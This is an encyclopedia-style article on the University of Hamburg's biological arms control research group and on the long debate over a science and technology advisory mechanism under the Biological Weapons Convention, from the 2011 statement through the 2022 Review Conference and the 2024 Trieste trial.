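# The Hamburg Research Group for Biological Arms Control and science and technology review under the Biological Weapons Convention

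## The Convention, the Hamburg group and its early work

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological and toxin weapons. It opened for signature in 1972, entered into force in 1975, and was the first international treaty to outlaw an entire category of weapons. By September 2025 it had 189 member states, according to the BWC Implementation Support Unit's background paper *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological...* (2025). The Convention has no inspectors and no standing body of scientists to advise its members on what advances in biology mean for the ban, though in 2022 the members set up a Working Group to recommend, among other things, a mechanism for providing such advice. A small research group at the University of Hamburg has worked on the treaty since 2003. Its early work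 dealt with the related problem of how to judge whether a state was complying with the treaty.

### What the treaty bans, and who looks after it

Article I, reproduced in the BioWeapons Prevention Project's *BioWeapons Monitor 2014* (2014), bans biological agents and toxins, "whatever their origin or method of production", in types and quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". It also bans weapons, equipment and means of delivery designed to use such agents or toxins for hostile purposes. The article does not list specific agents. A laboratory may therefore keep anthrax bacteria to test a vaccine, but not in a quantity that no peaceful work could explain.

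Article I bans biological agents according to their purpose, a rule lawyers call the general purpose criterion. It therefore covers any organism made for a weapon, including one that nobody could have designed in 1972. In *Science, Technology, and the Biological Weapons Convention*, Hart and Trapp (2012) describe the criterion as the legal mechanism that keeps the ban relevant as science advances, but add that member states have given too little thought to putting it into practice. Someone still has to work out which new techniques make a forbidden purpose easier to pursue or hide.

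The treaty leaves that job to the member states. Article XII called for a conference, five years after entry into force, to review how the Convention was working and take account of relevant new science and technology. The members held the first Review Conference in 1980 and the ninth in 2022. They decide by consensus, so any member state can block a decision. They also meet every year. When Hart and Trapp wrote, members could discuss science at these annual meetings but could not make decisions about it.

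Article X obliges members to facilitate the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information for peaceful uses of biology, while Article III forbids them to help anyone acquire biological weapons. A sale of laboratory equipment can fall under both. *Managing Technology Transfers under the Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention* (Zmorzynska and Jeremias, 2012), a paper from the Hamburg group, describes the resulting dispute. Many developing countries in the Non-Aligned Movement, the large bloc of states that stood outside the Cold War alliances, want active transfers of technology. They object to the export controls coordinated by the Australia Group, an informal arrangement of 40 supplier states to which no Non-Aligned country belonged. Other governments, including Russia's and Germany's, point to the aid and cooperation they already provide elsewhere. Zmorzynska and Jeremias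 found that states mostly repeated their positions in the debate.

Unlike the Chemical Weapons Convention, the BWC has no international organisation to implement it. It has a small Implementation Support Unit, which the member states created in 2006 and fund. The unit sits in the Geneva branch of the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs. Lecture slides by Jeremias and Himmel (2015), *Biologische Grundlagen der Friedensforschung*, gave its staff as "3 [sic!]", and in 2022 the member states raised the number from three to four. The unit runs meetings, helps states with national implementation and collects the confidence-building measures, which are yearly declarations on matters such as high-risk laboratories, biodefence programmes and disease outbreaks. It has no verification tasks.

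From January 1995, member states negotiated a legally binding protocol in a body called the Ad Hoc Group. The protocol would have included on-site inspections and an international authority to carry them out. On 25 July 2001, after 23 sessions, the US ambassador Donald Mahley told the group that Washington could not support the draft. *U.S. Says Biological Weapons Protocol Would "Not Achieve its Objectives"* (International Information Programs, 2001) reported his objections that it would "not improve our ability to verify compliance" and would put national security and confidential business information at risk. The talks collapsed that summer (Whitehair and Brugger, *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection*). At the Review Conference late that year, the United States also asked for a formal end to the Ad Hoc Group, which no other country wanted, according to the Arms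 Control Association. States were left with the much more limited annual meetings they agreed on in 2002.

Zmorzynska and Jeremias judge that the dispute over export controls would have been one of the biggest obstacles to a protocol even if the United States had supported one.

### The group and its names

The Virtual Biosecurity Center's directory entry *University of Hamburg* dates the group's founding to the summer of 2003, under the name Hamburg Centre for Biological Weapons and Arms Control. In March 2006 the university's new Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker Centre for Science and Peace Research began work and took in the existing group. *Ziele und Arbeitsweise des Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker-Zentrums für Naturwissenschaft und Friedensforschung* (Beisiegel and Kalinowski, 2007), the published version of their speeches at the opening, describes a group headed by Iris Hunger, with two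 doctoral students, Nicolas Isla and Gunnar Jeremias. Its four projects covered controlling science as a means of controlling weapons, confidence-building measures, monitoring exports and imports, and how to conduct inspections when a breach is suspected. Martin Kalinowski, the physicist who held the Centre's founding chair, named the BWC's lack of verification as one of two examples of the urgent practical problems the Centre had been set up to study.

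Jeremias, a political scientist who also studied law and biology, joined as a research associate in August 2005 and has led the group since January 2012, according to the University of Hamburg's page *Dr. Gunnar Jeremias*. In 2017 the Centre established a wider unit, the Interdisciplinary Research Group for the Analysis of Biological Risks (INFABRI). It covers natural epidemics, laboratory accidents and bioterrorist attacks, and the University of Hamburg lists microbiologists, epidemiologists, mathematicians, computer scientists, sociologists and political scientists among its members. The EU Non-Proliferation Consortium's profile *University of Hamburg* calls the older group a "subsidiary" of INFABRI and names Jeremias as head of both. In October 2026 the Centre's website named only ten staff for its entire research programme.

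### The statement of December 2011

In a one-page statement to the Seventh Review Conference in Geneva on 6 December 2011, the Research Group for Biological Arms Control (2011) set out what it thought the treaty needed. International discussion had concentrated on bioterrorism for ten years, and the group granted that the BWC meetings had done some good there, through better national laws, more oversight of science and earlier warning of outbreaks. But it held that the Convention's main task was to stop states from turning their biotechnology into weapons. Few governments worried about that in 2011, but the group warned that new technology, new security assessments and changed perceptions of threat could one day make such weapons attractive to states. It said that a system that left implementation to each country, with little international scrutiny, "might come back to haunt us" if that happened.

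The BWC therefore most urgently needed a way to assess compliance. This is particularly difficult in biology because most of the relevant equipment and materials are dual-use, meaning that they serve peaceful and hostile purposes equally well. An inspector can count a plant's fermenters, the vessels in which manufacturers grow microbes, but the count doesn't show why they are there. The group argued that verification must therefore clarify intent, and that it can raise or maintain confidence that a state is complying but cannot give a yes-or-no answer except in the most severe cases.

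Mahley had turned down the protocol partly because it would not improve the American ability to verify compliance. The group in effect conceded that strict verification was out of reach, but argued that something weaker was still worth having. Whether it is worth having depends on how governments become confident that others are complying, and two governments could draw opposite conclusions from the same information. Jeremias returned to the point in a talk for the treaty's fortieth anniversary, *The future of confidence building in biological arms control* (2015), saying that deciding whether information is sufficient is not a scientific exercise and that many parties understand compliance differently.

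The group proposed three elements for its mechanism. It gave most weight to continuous information monitoring, a routine check that states are not using their existing capabilities to make weapons. This monitoring would draw on open sources and the confidence-building declarations, on which the group already published a yearly reader. Another element was challenge investigations, for serious allegations of development or use. The group wanted closer ties between the Convention and the UN Secretary-General's mechanism, which investigates alleged use of chemical and biological weapons.

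The group wanted a middle level between routine monitoring and a politically charged investigation, and it found one in Article V of the treaty, which lets states consult one another about problems. It asked member states to keep these consultations flexible and to report on them better. States had rarely used the procedure. By 2014 the BioWeapons Prevention Project could name only one multilateral case, from 1997, when Cuba asked for a meeting about an insect pest that it suspected a US agricultural aircraft had spread.

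All three elements existed in rudimentary form, so states could develop them piece by piece. The statement cited new technology as a reason states might one day want these weapons, and it proposed better assessment of compliance as the remedy. It did not propose a science advisory body.

### Following the trade in growth media

Among open sources, the statement singled out trade data. The idea begins with a weakness in export controls. In the late 1980s Iraq bought supplies for its biological weapons programme from several countries. Each licensing office saw only its own part of this trade, and no single transfer looked risky enough to block. Zmorzynska and Jeremias wanted someone to examine the transfers together.

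The data come from customs forms. Importers and exporters give each product a six-digit code from the Harmonized System, the World Customs Organization's product classification, which covers 98 per cent of international trade. Border services forward the codes to statistical databases such as UN Comtrade, where anyone can look up the value and volume of trade in a product for free.

Growth media, the nutrient mixtures in which laboratories grow bacteria, are the clearest example. An analyst would add up a country's imports over several years, check them against the exports its suppliers reported, and compare the total with what the country's known laboratories, hospitals and vaccine plants could plausibly use. A large surplus would need an explanation. UN inspectors in Iraq used a similar method in the 1990s. They charted the trade in relevant items, and Iraqi officials could not account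 for the vast amounts of growth media the country had imported. Iraq eventually admitted to developing biological weapons.

The charts worked in Iraq because inspectors with a Security Council mandate could show them to officials and press for an answer. Comtrade on its own gives only national totals, which do not identify the final user. A surplus might mean a weapons programme, a new vaccine plant that the analyst had missed, or a warehouse of spoiled stock. A normal import record would not clear a state either, since it could be making its own growth media. Jeremias said in 2015 that open sources produce "no proof" but allow people to "ask qualified questions", and he gave the consumption of unusual amounts of growth media as an example.

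Customs codes were another obstacle. In biotechnology, only prepared growth media had their own code, and every other relevant item shared a "basket" code with unrelated goods. In mid-2007 the Hamburg group asked the World Customs Organization for new codes and worked with its staff to draft them. The proposal reached the responsible sub-committee in May 2008 but went no further. Canada's representative reported that several delegations were uneasy about taking up a proposal from a university group and about the precedent it might set. They suggested that a state or an international organisation could revive it. In 2012 Zmorzynska and Jeremias were still looking for a sponsor.

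The researchers saw a second use for the figures in the dispute over Article X. The records that might expose a suspicious purchase also show which countries receive biotechnology and which do not, and states outside the Australia Group can consult them. That would at least give the two sides some common facts. The researchers acknowledged that neither trade monitoring nor the alternatives they considered, industry self-regulation and licences for end-users, could remove the risk of misuse.

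### Other open sources

By 2015 trade was one of several sources of information, including patents, scientific publications, satellite images, disease reports and social media. Jeremias called these "public technical means", as distinct from national means, which a single state keeps to itself, and international means, which a treaty organisation would use if the BWC had one. Lecture slides by Jeremias and Himmel show how the group used these sources. The group compared commercial satellite images of a military research site in Yekaterinburg, Russia, from 2005 and 2012, found renewed cooling towers, and asked what the site was now for and why its owners were renovating it. It also used published papers to map which Syrian biotechnology researchers wrote together. Jeremias and Himmel said that the method does not replace verification and that non-governmental groups choose their own indicators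 of compliance. This limits the method, because a government that dislikes a group's questions can dispute its indicators.

In 2008 the group joined organisations from South Africa, India and Britain in starting the *BioWeapons Monitor*, a series of country reports based on open sources, whose first edition appeared in December 2010. The main argument for such efforts was that states disclosed little. In *Can everyone help verify the bioweapons convention?*, Jeremias and Himmel (2016) put participation in the confidence-building measures at about 40 per cent of the 175 members, and about 30 of them made their reports public. Participation has since risen, reaching a record 113 states in 2025, about 60 per cent of the membership, according to the Implementation Support Unit.

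In one line of their 2015 slides, Jeremias and Himmel came closer to the question of scientific advice than the 2011 statement did. They argued that biological arms control has become preventive because there are no known weapons programmes to dismantle. They wrote that somebody has to recognise the relevant developments in science and technology, assess them and supply methods for monitoring them, but they did not name a body to do this.

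## Designs for a science advisory body, 2011 to 2022

When Jeremias and Himmel wrote in 2015 that somebody had to assess new science for the treaty, states had been proposing ways to do so for 35 years. Argentina asked for a "periodic evaluation" of science at the first Review Conference in 1980. The Soviet Union, Hungary and East Germany proposed a group of scientific experts in 1986, the European Union a Scientific Advisory Panel in 2001, and twelve Latin American states a follow-up mechanism of governmental experts in 2006. States agreed on none of them. *Exploring Science and Technology Review Mechanisms Under the Biological Weapons Convention* (Revill, Anand and Persi Paoli, 2021) collects these proposals and the many that followed. It was written for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), an autonomous research body within the UN. The designs of the 2010s came from governments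 and UN researchers, not the Hamburg group.

### Science review without an advisory body

Science and technology (S&T) review, the assessment of what new science means for the Convention, took place in two settings. Before a Review Conference, governments sent in papers on developments they thought relevant, and the Implementation Support Unit compiled a background document. Between conferences, diplomats and experts discussed science at short annual Meetings of Experts. Science was a regular topic there after the Seventh Review Conference of 2011, and from 2018 one of the meetings, known as MX2, dealt only with science.

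In 2016 the InterAcademy Partnership, a network of the world's science academies, drew up a list of faults in these meetings, which Revill and colleagues reproduce. States fixed the topics five years in advance, so a technique that emerged a year after a Review Conference could wait four years for a place on the agenda. Non-specialists and policy arguments took up too much of the time. Invited scientists described their field but often did not explain what it meant for the treaty, and there was little real discussion. States that raised specific questions did not get answers. Meanwhile, the yearly number of academic publications on biotechnology rose from 492 in 1990 to 3,519 in 2018, and the number of countries producing them rose from 31 to 113.

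The meetings also produced almost no lasting results. Ljupčo Gjorgjinski of North Macedonia, who chaired the 2018 Meeting of States Parties (the annual political meeting), later said that the programme had achieved "quite a lot on substance" but had made very little use of it. His successor, Yann Hwang of France, collated the proposals from the 2019 expert meetings, but one delegation, without giving a reason, blocked the collation from becoming an official document. Both men's accounts appear in CBW Events' *The Ninth BWC Review Conference* (2022), a series of daily reports by the long-standing treaty observer Richard Guthrie.

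A better agenda and better speakers would have dealt with most of the academies' complaints, but they would not have stopped the document from being blocked under the consensus rule. An advisory body could avoid that problem only if it could publish findings that some states disliked.

### What states proposed

In 2011 Australia, Japan and New Zealand proposed an annual review, with topics chosen each year by the Meeting of States Parties. This would have shortened the five-year wait between reviews, but it relied on diplomats to spot emerging science and turn it into a question that scientists could answer. It also required the annual meeting to be able to take decisions, and states still disagreed in 2022 about whether it could.

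Most of the detailed designs date from 2016, when states were preparing for the Eighth Review Conference. Russia proposed a Scientific Advisory Committee of 20 members, appointed by the three regional groups of member states (the Western Group, the Eastern European Group and the Non-Aligned Movement). Members would serve for five years and be chosen partly for their qualifications, publications and international experience. The committee would look for developments that could be used against the Convention or could benefit it, and for ways of strengthening national management of biological risks. It would meet for five days a year at the member states' expense, but any further sessions or working groups would have to be at no cost to them. The committee would try to reach its conclusions by consensus. If it could not, its report would include the minority view.

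The United States wanted every member state to be able to nominate technical experts, but suggested a limit of one or two each so that the body would not become "unwieldy". The experts would meet in person once a year and otherwise work by email and teleconference, and the Convention's annual chair would be responsible for their work. States would decide each year what the experts should produce, and the United States wanted it written in plain language. Britain similarly proposed that government experts meet for a week every spring, under a scientist whom the states would choose. Finland, Norway and Sweden also favoured open participation and wanted the body to make "concrete recommendations".

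Switzerland submitted papers on the review process and on who should sit on a review body. It asked for debates to be organised so that they stayed technical, and it examined ways to fund the body, which most other proposals left vague. Iran instead emphasised that S&T review should lead to more cooperation and sharing of know-how, which tied the subject to the old dispute over Article X.

The president of the Eighth Review Conference included a body open to every member state in the draft outcome. Iran then struck out the substantive parts of the document. According to CBW Events, Iran argued that a busy programme of meetings would make governments too comfortable with the status quo and so delay a legally binding agreement.

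Germany tried again in 2019, with the Netherlands and Sweden as co-sponsors. They proposed a Scientific and Technological Experts Advisory Forum of 21 members, seven from each regional group. States would appoint the members at each Review Conference for five years. To make up for the forum's small size, the Implementation Support Unit would keep a list of up to 20 further experts from each group. The forum would report both agreements and differences of opinion. Sweden, which had backed an open-ended body in 2016, was now supporting a limited one. Revill and colleagues point out that equal shares for the three groups do not reflect how many countries each group contains.

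### The chemical weapons board

Advocates of a limited board had a working example in the Scientific Advisory Board of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. The Chemical Weapons Convention directs the head of the OPCW, its implementing body, to establish the board. The BWC has no such clause, and *Assessing emerging technologies from an arms control perspective* describes S&T review under the BWC as relying entirely on the initiative of member states.

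The OPCW board has 25 members, up from 20 at the start. States nominate candidates, and the Director-General chooses among them for expertise and geographical spread. Members serve for three years, renewable once, and elect their own chair every year. The Director-General usually sends the board a specific question and passes its advice on to the states. The board can also suggest topics.

The board's 25 members cannot cover all of chemistry, so it invites guest speakers and sets up temporary working groups. It has also run workshops with the International Union of Pure and Applied Chemistry. Katie Smallwood, who studied the board for a doctoral thesis in 2009, found that the reports from these workshops heavily influenced the board's advice to the first two review conferences of the chemical treaty. A meeting costs about $45,000, and the OPCW provides the venue free.

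The board has had problems. Smallwood found that some members kept very close relationships with their national delegations. An observer in 2001 called the board a "dumping ground" for awkward questions that only appeared to be technical. In 2009, so many experienced members were due to leave that the Director-General extended the terms of five of them to avoid a severe gap in expertise.

The larger difficulty in copying the board is that the BWC has no director-general. In The Hague, the director-general picks the members, asks the questions, receives the answers and can intervene when terms expire. BWC states would have to assign each of these jobs and could disagree over any of them. If the regional groups pick the members, political bargaining may count for more than expertise. If a Review Conference sets the questions, any state can veto one. Revill and colleagues suggest that the chairs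 of the annual meetings, with help from the Implementation Support Unit, could take on new questions between Review Conferences. They also consider letting the experts choose their own questions within limits that states have agreed, but doubt that this is politically feasible.

### UNIDIR's three options

Revill and colleagues studied 20 scientific advisory bodies, interviewed 19 people with experience of such bodies and surveyed all 183 states then in the treaty. They ran the project jointly with the Implementation Support Unit and the German government, which had its own design under discussion. Forty-two states answered the survey: 17 from the Western Group, 7 from the Eastern European Group and 18 from the Non-Aligned Movement and other states. The researchers call the results illustrative rather than statistically representative, and states that cared about the subject were probably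 more likely to reply.

Of the 42 respondents, 39 thought an S&T mechanism important or essential. Twenty-three wanted limited participation and 12 wanted some kind of open-ended body, and opinion on this was split within both the Western and the Non-Aligned groups. The two groups differed much more over the mechanism's purpose. Sixteen of 17 Non-Aligned respondents thought it important or essential for the mechanism to deal with international cooperation, compared with 7 of 16 Western respondents.

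The researchers then developed designs for a limited board, an open-ended body and a hybrid that combines an open-ended meeting with a small committee. The hybrid would begin with an open week of technical discussion, possibly alongside a scientific conference. A rapporteur from the Implementation Support Unit would write a factual report on the discussion and send it to all states. The committee would turn the report into short briefings, assess the implications and recommend action where appropriate. Academics had also considered peer review and wikis alongside standing boards and ad hoc working groups. They too favoured a hybrid, because they thought S&T review needs varied inputs and openness about its methods and data.

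| | Limited board | Open-ended body | Hybrid model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 20 to 30 experts | One or two experts from each interested state | Open meeting, then a committee of 20 |
| Who selects them | States nominate; nobody yet has the job of choosing | Each state chooses its own | States nominate; the chair of the annual meeting chooses the committee |
| Meetings each year | One week, then three days | One week | One open week, then three days for the committee |
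| Estimated yearly cost | $405,090 | $319,030 | $399,873 |

The price differences are smaller than they look. Each estimate includes $188,580 for a full-time post in the Implementation Support Unit and $44,200 for translating a 40-page report. If the limited board drafted its report online instead of meeting a second time, its cost would fall to $329,630, about $10,600 more than the cost of the open-ended body. The open-ended figure also leaves out most travel costs, because it covers only 20 experts from poorer countries and assumes that other states pay for their own. None of the estimates includes interpretation, which can be expensive at UN meetings. Revill and colleagues calculated that many states would pay less than $100 a year for any of the three designs. Cost is therefore a weak reason to prefer one design, although states may still resist a new permanent charge. Ten of 40 respondents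 wanted to rely only on voluntary contributions, which interviewees from other bodies said made long-term planning difficult.

### Objections and replies

Some states object to a limited board on principle. One respondent wrote that all member states "have the right to participate in any discussion under the convention". Supporters of a board can point to regional quotas, which would represent every region but not every state. The hybrid goes further towards meeting the objection because any state can send an expert to the open week, but the 20 committee members would still write the recommendations. Even with an open-ended body, a government that cannot afford to send an expert gains little from its right to do so. All three budgets therefore pay for some experts' travel, and Revill and colleagues expect the difference in attendance to be smaller than the debate suggests.

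Critics of open-ended bodies usually object that governments will send whomever they like and the discussion will turn political. Thirty-one of 39 respondents supported explicitly instructing participants to keep to technical matters, and 26 supported having each participant declare that they were acting independently. Such promises are hard to enforce. A small board does not guarantee independence either, since some OPCW board members have close ties to their delegations. How members are chosen probably matters more than how many there are. Some World Health Organization committees invite scientists to apply, which weakens the link with governments, but the BWC proposals mostly left nomination to states.

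Members of a limited board would serve long enough to learn what the treaty requires and what diplomats need to know, whereas an open-ended body's membership might change every year and its members might find it harder to agree on useful advice. But a new technique may fall outside the expertise of a board's 25 members, and setting up a working group takes time. An open-ended body could draw on more specialists, and under UNIDIR's design any state could send it a question about an emerging issue. The hybrid would combine continuity with wider expertise, but it would require more organisation and add a second stage before states receive recommendations.

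A few states rated an S&T mechanism "not important" or only "somewhat important". They said that it was unjustified while the treaty had no verification, or that an institution for Article X should come first. A better design for the science body would not resolve these objections, because they concern what other states would give in return. Revill and colleagues accepted this, and judged that states were unlikely to agree on a mechanism except as part of a wider package.

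### The Ninth Review Conference

The conference met in Geneva from 28 November to 16 December 2022. Leonardo Bencini of Italy presided, and Gjorgjinski led the talks on science. Russia resubmitted its proposal for a Scientific Advisory Committee, Switzerland proposed an advisory process, and Canada and Germany submitted a paper with the same title as the UNIDIR study. The Non-Aligned Movement asked for a Cooperation Committee to carry out Article X. The Hamburg group and other non-governmental organisations addressed the delegates.

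Nearly every government that spoke about science in the opening debate supported a systematic review. Iran said any review should have "tangible results for developing states". According to CBW Events, by 6 December the science review had the most vocal support of any part of the package, but at least one delegation had strongly criticised it.

The text then shrank from draft to draft. The version that delegates received on 11 December contained a "Scientific Advisory Process" on the hybrid model and four proposed new staff posts, including one for a science officer. Two days later the process had become a "Scientific Advisory Board", still a hybrid but with many details removed, and the four posts had become two. Some delegations complained that they could no longer tell how the board's parts would work together. Others claimed that the package was unbalanced between science and Article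 X, but supporters replied that the two subjects were different and complemented each other. On 15 December the body became a "Scientific Advisory Group" with a smaller "Scientific Reporting Committee". In consultations that evening delegates cut the section on science further but left the one on cooperation mostly intact. At 11:10 p.m. a much smaller group moved to a room behind the conference hall to continue.

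By the next day, the details of both bodies had been cut from the draft. Iran had rejected most of the forward-looking package on 14 December and, when asked why, cited unilateral coercive measures, meaning sanctions. On the last day, Russia refused to accept the political declaration and the article-by-article review of the treaty, so the conference had no final declaration, but the science body was in a different part of the draft. Iran was probably responsible for the cuts to the science text, but this is unconfirmed because CBW Events does not identify the delegations that made them.

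The decision that survived is in paragraph 19 of Part II of the *Final Document of the Ninth Review Conference* (2022). The BWC states decided "to develop with a view to establishing a mechanism" that would review and assess relevant scientific and technological developments and advise the states on them. The mechanism was still to be created, and they asked the new Working Group to make "appropriate recommendations" for establishing it.

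In paragraph 18, States used almost the same words for a cooperation mechanism under Article X, but they described it as "open to all States Parties", a phrase they left out of the paragraph on science. A limited board, an open-ended body and a hybrid were all still possible. Another deadlock was also possible because the Working Group, too, decides by consensus. The group received 15 meeting days a year from 2023 to 2026, and the conference urged it to finish before the end of 2025 if possible. States did not specify that the Implementation Support Unit's new fourth member of staff would work on science.

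Lentzos reports in *Biological weapon disarmament and non-proliferation* that Bencini said afterwards that the outcome was "as far as we could go". Guthrie called the Working Group a significant step forward, but asked whether states would find it just as hard to reach consensus there.

North Macedonia had proposed terms of reference and rules of procedure for a science advisory process in working paper WP.65. States did not adopt the draft or refer to it in paragraph 19, but they told the Working Group to take account, as appropriate, of work that member states had already done, so it could use the North Macedonian text or any of the earlier designs.

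## The Hamburg group's contributions on science and technology since 2020

The Hamburg group asked for a science review process but did not propose any of these designs. Since 2020 its members have carried out several technology assessments of the kind such a process would have to produce. In 2024 Jeremias also gave the opening briefing at a trial run of a hybrid advisory body.

### Requests to the member states

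A speaker from the University of Hamburg addressed the member states in Geneva on 23 November 2021, the second day of the delayed 2020 Meeting of States Parties. The website of the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs lists the statement but files papers from that week under "Meeting of Experts (2020)", which obscures the date. The BioWeapons Prevention Project's *The opening day of the 2020 Meeting of States Parties* (2021) gives the same order of speakers, with Hamburg among seven organisations that spoke after a joint statement by non-governmental organisations (NGOs). Richard Guthrie, who wrote the project's daily reports, did not summarise Hamburg's statement, but he noted that delegates discussing science that day had mostly stopped arguing for a purely limited or purely open-ended body and were talking about a hybrid.

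The Hamburg group, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and a global health centre at Georgetown University prepared the *Joint NGO Statement* (2022) to the Ninth Review Conference. Seventeen organisations and 87 individual experts supported it. Jeremias helped prepare the text, and his colleagues Mirko Himmel, Anna Krin and Dunja Sabra endorsed it.

The NGOs asked states to establish a "scientific review process" that would monitor and analyse new developments, forecast which might matter to the Convention, and bring scientists and diplomats together. They wanted the Implementation Support Unit to have a science officer with a mandate and resources to support the process. They also asked for closer cooperation with the OPCW and its Scientific Advisory Board, because chemistry and biology increasingly overlap. Toxins and bioregulators (molecules that control processes in the body)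 can fall under both the chemical and the biological treaty.

The NGOs did not say who should sit on the review body, who should choose its members or who should set their questions, although states had disagreed on these points for years. They were more specific about cooperation, proposing a committee of experts from member states, civil society, international organisations and the Implementation Support Unit. So many signatories may have been unable to agree on more than a general request on science.

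The NGOs were clearer about tactics. Unlike the governments that insisted on a package, they held that the desire for comprehensive improvement should not delay progress where states already agreed. They also wanted states to consider new science as a source of tools for monitoring and investigation. This fits the Hamburg group's interest in compliance, which goes back to its 2011 statement and earlier, but the text had so many contributors that it is impossible to tell which requests came from Hamburg.

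One of the endorsing organisations was CBWNet, a German research network on chemical and biological weapons that the Hamburg group had joined in April 2022. The German research ministry funded the network for four years. Its other members were the Institute for Peace Research and Security Policy in Hamburg, the University of Giessen and the Peace Research Institute Frankfurt, according to *Abschlussbericht der BMBF Nachwuchsgruppe BIGAUGE* (Jeremias, 2023), the final report on another of the group's projects.

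The Hamburg group is not known to have proposed a design for an advisory body. Jeremias's publication list on the University of Hamburg website has no title on the subject, and its only entry for 2022 is about options for Article X. A CBWNet paper or the 2021 speech could still contain a proposal. In his later talks, Jeremias came closest in the slides for *Artificial Intelligence Possible Risks and Benefits for BWC and CWC* (Jeremias 2024). With negotiations on a scientific advisory board and verification ahead, he asked there, without giving an answer, whether it was easier to set up a new mechanism or adapt an existing one.

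### Judging technologies in advance

The group's most ambitious attempt at a general method was BIGAUGE, a project that Jeremias led from June 2017 to April 2023 and for which the research ministry approved about €3.1 million. The team wanted to write software that could analyse any biological risk, whether from nature, an accident, high-risk research or a deliberate attack. In the final report, Jeremias concedes that the team could not achieve this in its full breadth. It instead wrote three programs that simulate the spread of infectious diseases. During the pandemic, Hamburg's health authority requested calculations from one of these programs for about three months as a test. The results did not differ significantly from those of the Robert Koch Institute, Germany's public health agency.

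The researchers covered seven disciplines and worked for six years but could not put all biological risks on one scale, so they assessed the risk of misuse through separate studies of particular technologies and pathogens. An advisory body would probably have to do the same, because a committee that meets for a week or two each year is unlikely to develop such a scale.

In 2020 Frieß, Giese, Rößing and Jeremias published a paper on how to assess what they called novel invasive environmental biotechnologies before anyone uses them. It appeared around the end of a one-year pilot study in which the Hamburg group and the University of Natural Resources and Life Sciences in Vienna examined whether gene drives could cause conflicts. A gene drive is a genetic element that nearly all of an organism's offspring inherit, so a small release could spread it through a wild population and across borders.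 It would be very difficult to recall, so waiting for evidence from actual use before assessing it could be too late. However, there is little experience against which to check an early assessment.

The two universities extended the approach in a project on synthetic biology, the design and construction of biological parts and organisms, which began in October 2023. *Synthetic biological weapons*, a project description by the funder, the Deutsche Stiftung Friedensforschung, sets out the method. The researchers first describe a technology's characteristics and its potential for misuse, including in combination with other new technologies. They then write four scenarios and check whether each is plausible, based on how simple and accessible the techniques are and which rules already apply. Expert workshops consider what further rules might be needed at every level, from the individual scientist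 to the BWC. The workshops would supply the link to the treaty that the InterAcademy Partnership had found missing from the Convention's expert meetings.

*Anthrax revisited* (2023), by Sabra, Krin, Romeral, Frieß and Jeremias, examines whether newer technologies could now make anthrax, which had appeared repeatedly in weapons programmes over the previous century, easier or cheaper for terrorists to use. The researchers borrowed from horizon scanning, a method of searching systematically for early signs of change. According to Jeremias, they traced every stage of a hypothetical plot under present-day conditions. Their policy conclusion, stated in the paper's subtitle, is that assessing the unpredictable can improve biosecurity.

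Examining each stage separately can help governments see where an existing control still works and where technology has weakened it. It does not show how likely an attack is, because one stage may have become easier while another remains as hard as before, and few people may want to attempt them all. Publishing an official review would also be difficult, because a precise account of what has become easier could help an attacker.

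### AI and the treaties

In a 2023 CBWNet working paper, Krin and Jeremias considered the risks and benefits of AI for the biological and chemical weapons treaties. Jeremias gave a talk with the same title at a congress in Ankara in November 2024. In his slides, he went through the treaties' main norms and asked how each might apply.

The convention's basic prohibitions already cover the use of AI to help make a biological weapon, though Jeremias asked to what extent. Article IV requires members to implement the ban at home and might be a basis for asking them to outlaw the misuse of AI. He also raised the use of AI to gather data relevant to Article VII, which covers assistance to states endangered by a breach. Another question is what the Article X duty to exchange equipment and information means for AI. Export controls would be awkward to apply because regulators would have to decide whether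 to control the hardware, the software, access to cloud computing or the results.

Jeremias focused mostly on proteins when discussing risks. AI can predict their structures and help researchers design proteins that do not exist in nature, which could include harmful bioregulators. The same capability can speed up the development of medicines against them. He also thought it quite likely that someone would use AI to spread disinformation about biological or chemical weapons.

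Jeremias was more sceptical about chatbots. One study had concluded that students without a technical background could use them to learn how to obtain dangerous pathogens, but he asked whether highly intelligent students could not have found the same information without AI. He noted that people had also called genome editing, DNA sequencing and synthetic biology "game changers", yet there was no known military or terrorist use of them as weapons. The comparison is a fair warning against exaggeration, but it is weaker as evidence about AI because AI can help its users with many technologies at once. The lack of known cases also does little to rule out secret programmes.

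Most of the benefits Jeremias listed concern verification. Before any suspected breach, AI could help with disease surveillance, screen orders for synthetic DNA, check the confidence-building declarations and look for patterns in satellite images. After an attack, it might help investigators trace the agent to a laboratory. Jeremias concluded that the two treaties could not be the main means of governing AI and suggested a separate multilateral convention. He still wanted the treaties' members to stay informed about AI, and asked whether the confidence-building measures should include it.

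Advances in AI have since made parts of this assessment outdated. In 2024 Jeremias still questioned whether the technology worked for such purposes at all. In March 2025 the US National Academies judged that people could design biomolecules, including toxins, with current or near-term AI tools, according to the University of Cambridge's *Understanding AI-enabled biological threats*. General-purpose models mostly answered questions in 2023, but by late 2026 they could carry out long technical tasks, so whether a student could find the same text elsewhere is no longer an adequate test of what they add. Laboratory work remains a separate obstacle. Interest in AI's benefits has also grown. Annett, DiEuliis and Giordano (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence*, discuss a recent announcement that AI will be used to support compliance with the BWC.

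### The Trieste trial

The InterAcademy Partnership worked with the US National Academies to test the hybrid model in 2023 and 2024. The organisers had planned one meeting but realised they needed two to imitate both parts of a hybrid. An online meeting on 14 November 2023 stood in for the open-ended body, with identical morning and afternoon sessions for different time zones. A smaller group met in Trieste, Italy, on 27 and 28 February 2024. According to the InterAcademy Partnership's *Science and Technology Advisory Mechanism for the Biological Weapons Convention* (2024), the organisers invited 38 participants from 32 countries, plus 20 online observers.

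The organisers put scientific credentials before nationality when choosing participants, whom they found through the academies, their own networks and recommendations from BWC member states. They balanced the group across the five UN regions rather than the three regional groups that BWC states use, and also considered gender and career stage. Participants wore personal name tags to show that they did not represent governments. Peter McGrath of the InterAcademy Partnership chaired the meeting, with four vice-chairs from Uganda, Trinidad and Tobago, the United States and Switzerland. The two rapporteurs came from the Pasteur Institute of Iran and an Argentine organisation, and Jonathan Forman of the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States played the part of science adviser.

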